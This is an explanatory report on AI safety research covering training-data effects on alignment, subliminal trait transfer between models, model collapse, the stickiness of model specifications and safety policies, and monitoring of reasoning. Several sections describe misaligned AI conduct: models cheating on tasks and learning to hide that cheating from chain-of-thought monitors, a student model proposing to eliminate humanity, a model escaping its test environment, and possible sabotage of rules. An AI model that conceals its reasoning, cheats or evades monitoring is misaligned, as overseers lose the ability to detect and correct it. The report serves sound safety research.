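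The model trained on misalignment text throughout saw all the misalignment text that the midtraining-only model saw, plus another 5 billion tokens of it during pretraining. Yet after identical post-training, it made misaligned choices half as often. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to target, similar to what Li and colleagues proposed for toxic text. But the model's misalignment had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still training on misalignment text, and Tice and colleagues have no good explanation for that.

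A model trained on misalignment text during midtraining was worse than the unfiltered model even after post-training, so developers can't assume that harmful text does more damage the earlier it appears. An error late in base training may be more urgent to fix than an earlier one. However, each kind of model was trained only once, so the difference could be due to the random seed.

Tice and colleagues also tested whether more training would weaken the effects. After training on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the finished models were about as misaligned as they had been after post-training. This is evidence against the elasticity that Ji and colleagues reported, at least for harmless later training. But fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sporting advice made all four models broadly misaligned, including the one whose training had included alignment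 text throughout, so that text did not lock in good behaviour.

How well alignment text works also depends on its content. Stories with friendly AI characters were much less effective than documents about the kinds of scenario in the test, perhaps because most of a story is about something else. Models trained on the more effective documents lost between 2 and 4 percentage points on average across seven tests of general ability.

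### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing more systematically. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The models trained on text with the harmful passages removed until they switched to a mixture that included safety data. The switch came at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never.

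To make the safety data, the researchers had another language model rewrite some of the harmful passages to explain why the behaviour was dangerous, and turn the worst into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. In one version of the experiment, they also scattered a tag through harmful passages to mark them as potentially unsafe, so that the model being trained learned to predict the tag when a text was turning harmful.

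The best time to switch depended on the decoding method later used to produce the model's answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding method uses these probabilities to generate text. Ordinary top-*k* sampling picks each token at random from the *k* most likely, here ten. SafeBeam instead keeps ten possible answers going at once and discards the half that are most likely, by the model's estimate, to lead to the unsafe tag.

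Sam and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests after pretraining, after instruction tuning (post-training on sample conversations), and after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can accidentally weaken a model's safety training. They also searched for strings of text that would make each model comply when added to a harmful request.

| Test | Best start with top-*k* sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
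|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Attack with added text | Little difference | 20% to 60% |

SafeBeam works only if the model predicts the unsafe tag accurately, and starting early gives the model the whole run to learn when the tag appears. In support of this, Sam and colleagues found that a simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated safe from harmful text best when the tags had been there from the start. Top-*k* sampling doesn't use the tag, so the answers depend on how the model tends to continue text. Sam and colleagues suspect that safety data works better with top-*k* sampling once the model has learned general language, because a model that gets the data too early may learn only shallow rules. They present both explanations as hypotheses, and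 neither explains why a later start did better against added text under SafeBeam.

The comparison also mixes timing with quantity. A model that switches at the start trains on the safety mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that switches at 60% trains on it for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, so the amount alone can't explain the results. That finding rules out the idea that more safety data is always better, but a moderate amount might still be best regardless of when the model sees it. Settling the question would require giving each model the same amount of safety data at different times.

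A developer that has trained on filtered text for 60% of the run can still add safety data and, with ordinary sampling, get a safer base model than if it had kept filtering to the end. But it loses some of the usefulness of SafeBeam. A data choice made early in pretraining can therefore affect which safety methods work well years later, even if the developer had no plans to use them at the time.

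### What a correction costs

The table compares ways a developer with the unfiltered base model could make up for not having included alignment text in the training data. It relies on figures from Tice and colleagues. Training one of their models from start to finish took about 20,000 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics chip), which they price at $1.75 each. If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, that is about 36 GPU hours per billion tokens. The table uses this rate, adds about 30 GPU hours for the final stage of post-training, and leaves out the cost of writing the documents.

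| Correction | GPU hours | Cost | Misaligned choices afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary post-training only | 175 | $300 | 34% |
| Another billion tokens with alignment text, then post-training | 210 | $370 | 9% |
| New midtraining with alignment text, then post-training | 2,000 | $3,500 | 14% |
| New model from scratch with alignment text throughout | 20,000 | $35,000 | 9% |

The developer could get the same result as retraining for about 1% of the cost. Post-training alone looks poor in this comparison, but post-training aimed at reducing deception and power-seeking might do much better. The proportions may also differ for frontier models, where post-training probably uses a much larger share of the compute. If they held for a $1 billion training run, the extra alignment text would cost about $2 million, not counting the cost of repeating post-training and safety tests.

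Saved checkpoints let a developer completely undo some mistakes at low cost. A developer that discovers misalignment text in its midtraining data can return to the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and repeat midtraining without the text, for a tenth of the cost of a new model. If the text was in the pretraining data from the beginning, every checkpoint has been trained on it. Judging by the single run by Tice and colleagues, though, that developer might be better off not removing the text.

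Restoring removed knowledge could take more computation than removing it. One of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs used about 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations and took 15,632 GPU hours. Building and applying the most computationally demanding filter added 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83%. If only retraining would bring the knowledge back, undoing the filter would take about 120 times as much computation as building and applying it. The fine-tuning that failed to restore the knowledge took 17 hours on two GPUs, about 0.2% of the GPU time needed to train a new model. Adding the removed text during midtraining would take roughly 9% of the computation needed for a new model, but nobody yet knows how well it would work.

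For outsiders trying to reverse data filtering, the main expense may be data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can fine-tune a model for 100 steps can easily afford thousands more. Good training data is harder to get, and the documents and questions behind their own tests had cost other researchers over $200,000 to produce. The developer already has the text it filtered out, so it can reverse the filtering more easily than an attacker can.

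A developer may want that text back for reasons unrelated to safety. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that remove low-quality web pages and found that, with enough computing, models trained on the unfiltered collection did better than models trained on any of the filtered versions tested. A filter that helps with today's computing may therefore hurt when more is available. Dropping the filter from the next pretraining run takes almost no work if the developer kept the removed pages. Otherwise, the developer has to collect them again, and some may no longer be online.

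## Do models pass traits on to their successors?

A developer that collects web pages again today will also pick up text that earlier language models wrote, along with a great deal that people have written about those models. It probably trains its new model on answers from its old ones, too. Each of these lets one generation shape the next without anyone choosing which habits to keep. The name for this, direct inertia, comes from Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, a 2026 essay by a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. (The essay treats the reluctance of companies and users to change as separate kinds of inertia.)

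Much of a model's influence on its successors comes through synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. A developer runs its current model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, and adds the correct answers, often with the reasoning that led to them, to the next model's training data. Developers have less control over public text. Tice and colleagues changed their models' dispositions by training them on invented documents about AI systems, and Forethought thinks a model could similarly pick up what people say online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT", although post-training might remove much of the effect.

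A model can pick up traits from an earlier model's attempts at tasks, even when developers choose those attempts only because they are correct. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then threw out every attempt in which it cheated. They trained a second model on the rest, without the instruction, and it still became more inclined to cheat. The likely reason is that the remaining attempts contained reasoning about whether to cheat. A stricter filter might have removed that reasoning, so the experiment shows only that checking the outcome is not enough to prevent the effect.

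Forethought concedes that a developer can probably overwrite a narrow, easily noticed behaviour by training on examples of the opposite. It expects more trouble with general attitudes and with goals that affect everything a model does.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a real habit of the narrow kind. The company's models began using more and more metaphors about goblins and other creatures because a reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality happened to favour them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so a third appeared in responses where users hadn't chosen that style. A feedback loop in training had spread the habit. If high-scoring answers are used as examples in later training,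 any verbal tics in them become part of the training data too.

OpenAI withdrew the personality and removed the reward, but the habit had already grown over several generations, and GPT-5.5 showed it in early testing. That alone doesn't prove inheritance, since each model may have trained on the same faulty reward. Separating the two explanations would require training a model on the old answers without the reward.

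### Owls in a list of numbers

Some traits pass from one model to another through data in which nobody can see them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this as subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published a later version of their paper in April 2026. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that mentioned owls, then fine-tuned a "student", built on the same underlying model, on the remaining numbers. The student was never told to love owls, but it named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

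Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to be broadly misaligned. Students trained on these teachers' numbers became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity.

Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when teacher and student shared a base model. A short calculation shows why that would help. Let *w* be the shared starting weights, and let the teacher's weights be *w* + *d* once it has the trait. If *d* is small, the teacher's outputs on any set of prompts differ from the student's by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes. Training the student to close that gap changes its weights by

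η*J*ᵀ*Jd*,

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

*d* · η*J*ᵀ*Jd* = η|*Jd*|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about, and it usually moves towards it. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different *J*, the two *J*s no longer combine into a square, and the student could move either way. The calculation fits fine-tuned teachers best, because an instruction to love owls doesn't change the teacher's weights. It also covers only one small step, but *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the alignment lasts over many steps in experiments with handwritten digits.

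Sharing a base model helps a lot in passing traits from teacher to student, but it isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what teacher and student had in common, using Pythia models with 160 million parameters. They gave teachers a favourite animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and counted the runs in which a student was more likely to name that animal than any control student was.

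| What teacher and student share | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The medians exclude failed runs, so the typical effect between unrelated models is even smaller than 0.8 points, although one pair reached 61. The second row is odd because sharing starting weights still seemed to make transfer easier after each model had gone through a full pretraining run on differently ordered text. The OLMo models that Tang and colleagues also tested showed no such advantage, so this effect may be specific to Pythia.

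The effect may be more fragile than the owl figures suggest. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on instead. They found that transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. One student model named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in its training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, close to the original model's 9%.

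Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they fine-tuned all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation. But longer training on the numbers, which could strengthen the preference, also made students worse at predicting ordinary text, which a developer would notice. The dependence on the prompt is only partly reassuring, because a trait that appears only under one system prompt could easily escape tests that use another.

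### Correct answers with a disposition attached

Experiments with lists of numbers are easy to control, but developers mostly train models on language. Gisler, He and Qiu (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, 2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects. They discarded paraphrases that another model judged unfaithful and any that contained words linked to the animal. When the teacher had been told to love dolphins, students trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11 points for eagles and only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and for owls it could have been due to chance.

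They also had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins. Its students still chose dolphins 18 points more often, so the preference can't have come from the meaning of the sentences.

*Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary practice. Tang and Yen made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing than the original to accept a risk of human harm to meet a business goal, and one less willing. Each version answered the same science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen used only questions that every version could get right and kept one correct answer per question from each version. They trained smaller student models on these answers, and no student shared a base model with the teachers. They then tested the students on management scenarios that forced a choice between a goal and people's safety. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 59% of scenarios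 when trained on the cautious teacher's answers and in 31% when trained on the harm-accepting teacher's. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 52% and 28%.

The two teachers would have chosen different next tokens at only about 2% of positions, mostly at everyday words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of training removed 59% of the gap for Granite and 29% for Qwen. Having a third model rewrite all the answers didn't remove the gap either.

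Tang and Yen then tried to correct students of the harm-accepting teacher by training them on pairs of better and worse responses to sensitive requests. They did the same with students of the original, unmodified teacher:

| Student | Teacher | Avoids harm before correction | Avoids harm after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 46% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31% | 39% |
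| Granite-4.1-8B | Original | 45% | 73% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28% | 66% |

The difference between teachers persisted in both students after correction. But the corrected Granite student avoided harm far more often than a student of the original teacher had before correction. A developer that cares only about the final level of safety could be satisfied with that. The method of correction matters a great deal, since training the same students on sample safe answers cut harm avoidance to between 3% and 8%.

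A second teacher, built from a Mistral model, had weaker effects, and its three Granite students hardly differed. Neither teacher family consistently changed how often students complied with plainly harmful requests. The experiment shows that correct answers can pass a disposition between model families, but not that they usually do.

A model can influence its successor even if the successor never trains on text the model wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model wrote strings of invented syllables or numbers and learned only from the scores given by a judge model with a favourite animal. Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals, 17 showed clear transfer of the judge's preference. The shifts were tiny, typically changing the relative odds of two animal names by about 7%, and in most cases the animals that students named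 hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family than the student.

Finding the training data that passes on a trait is difficult. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, used a model's gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to a preference. For a student that had come to prefer dogs, the top-ranked 10% of tokens had as much effect as the full dataset. The method worked much less well for elephants, and they found no consistent explanation for the difference. Removing tokens on which differently trained teachers disagree usually worked better, but this requires access to the other teachers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that existing prevention methods assume the developer already knows which trait to look for.

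### Copies of copies

When each generation of models trains on the output of the last, the models can also gradually lose information about the original human text. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to this effect, called model collapse, in 2024.

A model that only counts words shows how this works. Suppose that 1 word in 1,000 of the human text is "heron", and that each new model learns from 1,000 words written by the previous one. The chance that none of those words is "heron" is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the next model gives the word a probability of zero and never writes it, so no later model can learn it, which makes the word's absence an absorbing state. Common words last longer but eventually disappear too, until only one word is left, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse.

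One measure of variety is the chance that two words picked at random from a model's output are different. If each model trains on *n* words of its predecessor's output, this chance is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* on average each generation, so it halves in about 0.69*n* generations. That is 693 generations for 1,000 words, and over a trillion for a real training set of trillions of tokens. Rare facts are much more likely to disappear, because their survival depends on how often they come up. A fact expected to appear once in the next training set has a 37% chance of vanishing, however large the set is. With ten expected appearances, the chance is about 1 in 22,000.

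Real models also make systematic mistakes. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats repeated training as a random walk of the model's parameters and finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

All of this assumes that each generation throws the old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse no longer occurs if developers add synthetic data to the human text and keep both. The word counter then becomes a version of Pólya's urn. The original "heron" stays in the collection, while each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total: a half, then a third, then a quarter. If the human text counts as generation 1 and every batch is the same size, generation *k* reduces variety by a fraction of only 1/(*nk*²). Adding this up over every later generation gives

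(1/*n*)(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 0.64/*n*.

An endless series of generations that add to the data therefore loses less variety than a single generation that replaces it. As in the urn, though, nothing in this process pulls word frequencies back to where they started, whereas fresh human text does. If human text makes up a tenth of every training set, the gap between a word's frequency in the model and in human writing shrinks by a tenth per generation on average, and a lost word can return.

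Researchers still disagree. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one group that argues accumulating data only delays collapse, and another that finds collapse even in mixtures of real and synthetic data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) adds that a model trained on accumulated data does worse than one trained purely on real data. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* defines it as error that grows without limit, but lists several other definitions in use. A model that gets somewhat worse and then stops getting worse has collapsed under some of those definitions, but not under the paper's own.

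Commercial models in 2026 don't seem to be in runaway collapse. Forethought thinks almost all current models train on synthetic data, and their test scores have kept rising. Developers choose much of that data for its correct answers, whereas the simple models used to study collapse have no such filter. But tests of mathematics and programming would barely detect the loss of rare facts or unusual ways of writing, so a slower loss of variety is still possible.

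### Inheritance and drift

Subliminal learning makes successors resemble their predecessors, while model collapse makes them drift from the original. A model's values could likewise persist or drift. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a hypothetical scenario in which developers keep correcting the misalignment they find, and so select for misalignment they don't detect. Nobody has observed this in a series of models.

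Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 8% of candidate models have a visible flaw and another 2% have a hidden one. Tests catch 90% of the visible flaws and none of the hidden ones, and the developer discards every model that fails. This selection reduces the share of flawed models from 10% to about 3%, but most of the remaining flaws are hidden and therefore harder to find.

The chance of a hidden flaw grows over generations only if models inherit such flaws. If every generation starts afresh with a 2% chance of a hidden flaw, the tenth is no more likely to have one than the first. If each generation passes on any flaw it has and adds a 2% risk of its own, the chance by the tenth is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Anything that interrupts inheritance therefore limits this drift, and even weak detection helps. If tests caught just a fifth of hidden flaws in every generation, the chance would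 level off at about 8%.

The example optimistically assumes that the developer discards flawed models. Developers more often retrain them, and retraining may remove the visible part of a problem and leave the rest.

### What would break the chain?

Training a new base model from new random weights should stop most of the transfer that depends on teacher and student being alike. In the Pythia experiments, the median effect fell from 35.3 points to 0.8. Successive releases are therefore more likely to share hidden traits if they are built on the same base model. But a new base doesn't prevent the effect Tang and Yen found, in which students shifted towards teachers that had different base models.

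A developer could also pretrain on archived human text from before chatbots became common. This text would contain no answers from current models or discussion of them, and it would still include the rare facts that are lost when models train on other models' output. But the new model would lack information about recent events and software unless the developer added newer text, which would reintroduce model answers and discussion of models. Using the archive also wouldn't keep out reasoning traces from current models that are added later in training.

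Developers could keep using synthetic text, but more carefully, if they recorded where their data came from. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking the origin of data and testing the model that generated it, because inspecting the text can fail. Cloud and colleagues similarly think safety evaluations may need to cover the origins of models and training data. Kim and Choi's result means the records should also name the models that scored a student model's work.

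Testing the teacher reveals an unwanted trait only if the tests cover that trait. The harm-accepting Qwen teacher was about as good as the original at reasoning and refused harmful requests about as often. Only the management scenarios showed the difference. Even a test that covers the trait may not show how much of it students will pick up. Tang and colleagues used invented documents to give teachers a preference. When they moved the statements of that preference from the end of each document to the start, the teachers were about equally biased, but their students picked up much less of the bias.

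If a teacher turns out to be faulty, a developer with good records can correct the problem fairly easily by discarding that teacher's answers and having a better model answer the same questions. Tang and Yen found that replacing the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's made a student more careful without significantly changing its accuracy. Without records, the developer has to search for the responsible data or start again from material it trusts.

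As AI does more of the work in AI research, models will probably pass their traits on to their successors more strongly. A model that writes training problems, solves them and grades the results has more ways to affect its successor than one that only contributes a few sample answers. Developers will often use their own models for this work, and transfer is strongest between closely related models. If new generations also arrive faster, people will have less time to test each model before its output is used to train the next. AI could help with that testing, but a model from the same line may share the flaw it is supposed to find. A judge from another model family might avoid the transfer that Kim and Choi detected, but a developer that also trained on that judge's answers could import its traits instead.

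## Do adopted safety practices bind the developers that adopted them?

A new base model can stop traits passing from one model to the next, but the people who train it may still work from the same documents and serve the same customers. Forethought describes one kind of inertia that acts directly through training data and three that act through people and depend on institutions, users and public norms. It focuses on the model specification, a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. Developers write specifications for the near future. OpenAI aims its specification at models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects to make important changes to the one for its Claude models. Forethought worries that nobody will get round to replacing today's rules and that far more capable models will follow them as a result.

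### Three ways for a rule to stick

Forethought gives four reasons why a company would rather edit its specification than rewrite it. Lawyers, engineers and executives have agreed to the present text and would have to agree to a new one. The company may have built its training methods around the text's approach, which would make it hard to switch, for example, from describing a character to listing rules. Users have tested the present behaviour in billions of conversations, so staff know where it tends to go wrong, and they would know much less about a replacement. The people who wrote the specification are also proud of it.

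This institutional inertia could matter most if AI systems began to improve their successors very quickly. Forethought imagines a model whose intelligence doubles every week for two or three months. The people in charge would have many urgent decisions to make and would probably train each new model to its predecessor's specification, perhaps without noticing that they had made a choice. AI could help them rewrite the specification, but it may be much better at research with a clear measure of success than at judging which rules are best. If the model were misaligned, asking it to write the rules would give it an ideal chance to sabotage them.

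Users get used to how a model behaves, and other companies build software that depends on that behavior. Suppose a homework app relies on a model to refuse dangerous requests. If the model's next version refuses fewer of them, the app's maker has to add its own filter. Forethought compares such expectations to HTTP codes like "404 Not Found", which are hard to change because so many programs rely on them. It concedes that this affects only existing uses of AI, and that the most important uses may not have begun.

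Public norms can make a change politically difficult. If everybody knows that the main models are politically impartial, voters and customers will notice when a government demands a model that favours it. Without that expectation, the same demand might look harmless. Forethought thinks norms will protect good standards more than bad ones, although intense scrutiny could also block sensible changes. It doesn't know how strong the effect will be, and expects it to weaken if many more companies train leading models that behave differently from one another.

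A developer could try to avoid the problem by choosing only rules that would be good in any future. Forethought finds few such rules beyond honesty and impartiality. Even corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, could become harmful if a small group used obedient models to seize power.

Forethought therefore recommends that developers prepare for important changes. They could draft an alternative specification, collect training examples and tests for it, and try it on a small internal model or in a limited public release. Forethought also recommends special care at "wet cement" moments, when a new use of AI has no settled default. For example, AI agents rarely deal with anyone but their own users, and when they do, they behave inconsistently. A Claude model running a vending machine may give a polite customer far too good a deal, or bargain very hard.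 Developers also have to decide what an assistant with a camera should do with what it can infer from a user's room.

Preparing to change a rule has a drawback when the current rule is good. A ready-made dataset for making a model less corrigible would speed up an unjustified change as well as a justified one. A company should want its rules to be easy to change only if it expects to make better decisions later than it does now, and competition gives it some reason to doubt that it will.

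### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped that commitment less than two and a half years later, on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect.

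The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. It argued that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) added that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also thought a company acting alone might be unable to meet the policy's later requirements.

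Strict promises can also distort the risk assessments they depend on. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that declaring a model dangerous under the old policy could have forced Anthropic to pause or pay for very expensive safeguards. The company therefore had an incentive not to declare a model dangerous.

The pledge had never been as firm as many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but nobody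 outside the company's own governance can block a change. Institutional inertia didn't limit the company to small edits. It rewrote the policy in February and had revised it four more times by 8 July, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to maintaining the ASL-3 safeguards it activated in May 2025, including classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic weakened its promises about safeguards it hadn't built. For example, protecting model weights from theft by hostile states became a recommendation for the whole industry. This roughly fits Dixit's entry and exit thresholds, because Anthropic had already paid to develop the classifiers and only had to keep running them, whereas most of the cost of the stronger security still lay ahead.

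Version 3.0 also keeps a narrower commitment to delay. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that the model is safe. It will also wait if every competitor at the frontier has strong safeguards that Anthropic has not yet matched. The commitment doesn't bind Anthropic if even one serious competitor is close behind and lacks strong safeguards.

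Anthropic paused some of its work in 2026 even after dropping the pledge, though we can't know whether keeping it would have changed what the company did. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued.

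Anthropic said the delay was costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading can't show what a longer pause would cost. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused frontier training that summer, after one of its unreleased models escaped its test environment. Incidents and the judgement of a few executives may explain these pauses better than written policies do.

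In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals it describes as non-binding. One was to build an internal method for finding ways round its weapons classifiers that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. A goal can evidently influence a company even when there is no penalty for missing it. But Anthropic chose goals it thought it could achieve, so meeting one early doesn't show what it would do if a goal became very expensive.

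### Users who wanted their old model back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and users objected immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4o would return, a decision that Ticong's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (2025) describes as a swift reversal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 was better in most ways.

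*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists attachment and reactance (resistance to losing a choice) among the social mechanisms that could redirect AI development. Both probably contributed here, since many of the users were attached to GPT-4o's warmth and OpenAI had removed the option to select an older model.

The users won only a delay of about six months. BTW Media's *GPT-4o returns after GPT-5 backlash but with conditions* notes that free users didn't get the model back and that its future depended on demand. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that Altman promised plenty of notice before any later removal. OpenAI gave that notice in January 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

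These users were also not defending a safety practice. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too much, and some of what users missed may have been close to the behavior the company wanted to reduce. User habits protect whatever people notice and like, so they could preserve a risky trait as easily as a safe one, and they don't protect practices that users never see.

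### Reasoning that the graders don't read

One such practice concerns the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Staff or a monitoring program can read it for signs that a model is cheating on a task or planning something harmful. In reinforcement learning, the developer can choose whether the automated graders are given this reasoning or only the result.

If a grader takes points off for suspicious reasoning, the model can improve its score by cheating less, or by cheating just as much without writing about it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a model under this kind of pressure learned to hide its intentions while it kept cheating. The usual advice is therefore to keep graders from seeing the reasoning.

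A developer can abandon the practice by changing a training setting, or accidentally through a coding error. Letting the grader read the model's reasoning may help immediately, because the grader can then give credit for good methods and lead the model to write tidier explanations. Customers would see no difference, and outsiders would probably never learn of the change.

Going back is harder. If a developer lets graders see the reasoning for a month and then hides it again, the model may already have learned to write guardedly. Graders that can't see the reasoning neither penalize nor reward frankness, so nothing in the training pushes the model back to its earlier style, and any guardedness that remains is hysteresis in the weights.

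The developer could also easily mistake a drop in detected cheating for a drop in cheating. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks, and a monitor catches 90% of those cases while the model reasons openly but only 30% once its reasoning becomes guarded. The monitor then flags 3% of tasks instead of 9%, although the model cheats as often as before.

Training the model directly to be frank would require a grader that reads the reasoning, which would bring back the original problem. A safer remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the exposure and repeat the training done since then. The developer can do this only if it knows when the exposure began and kept the checkpoint. It also has to remove the guarded reasoning from any data saved for later models, since traits can pass through such data.

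It is uncertain how long a guarded style would last. Ji and colleagues found that further training quickly undid much of a model's safety training, and a learned habit of concealment might fade just as quickly. But a developer would need to confirm that it had faded, and the monitor it would normally use for this might not be reliable.

Keeping the practice may not be enough to keep models easy to monitor. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. They proposed a series of capability thresholds that developers could pass only after showing sufficient safeguards. The test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI often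 makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Its example is OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, which the company says hurt its competitive position.

A company that doesn't show its models' reasoning to its graders is in a similar position. It gives up some performance now and can't easily check whether its rivals are doing the same. Of the practices considered here, this is the one companies seem most likely to drop gradually, without announcing it.

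### What the law changes

A law can punish a developer for dropping a safety practice, and it can make the practice cheaper to keep by requiring it of everyone. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year to run, and a developer that adopts it alone also loses $100 million in sales to less careful rivals, for a total of $120 million. If every rival has to adopt it too, the cost falls to about $20 million, and most of the reason for dropping it disappears. A voluntary agreement would lower the cost in the same way if everyone trusted it.

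The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a test case for whether safety practices bind the developers that adopt them. President Trump and six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that breaks it may face embarrassment and the president's anger, but no legal penalty. The accord might still help companies trust each other, depending on how much the auditors see and publish.

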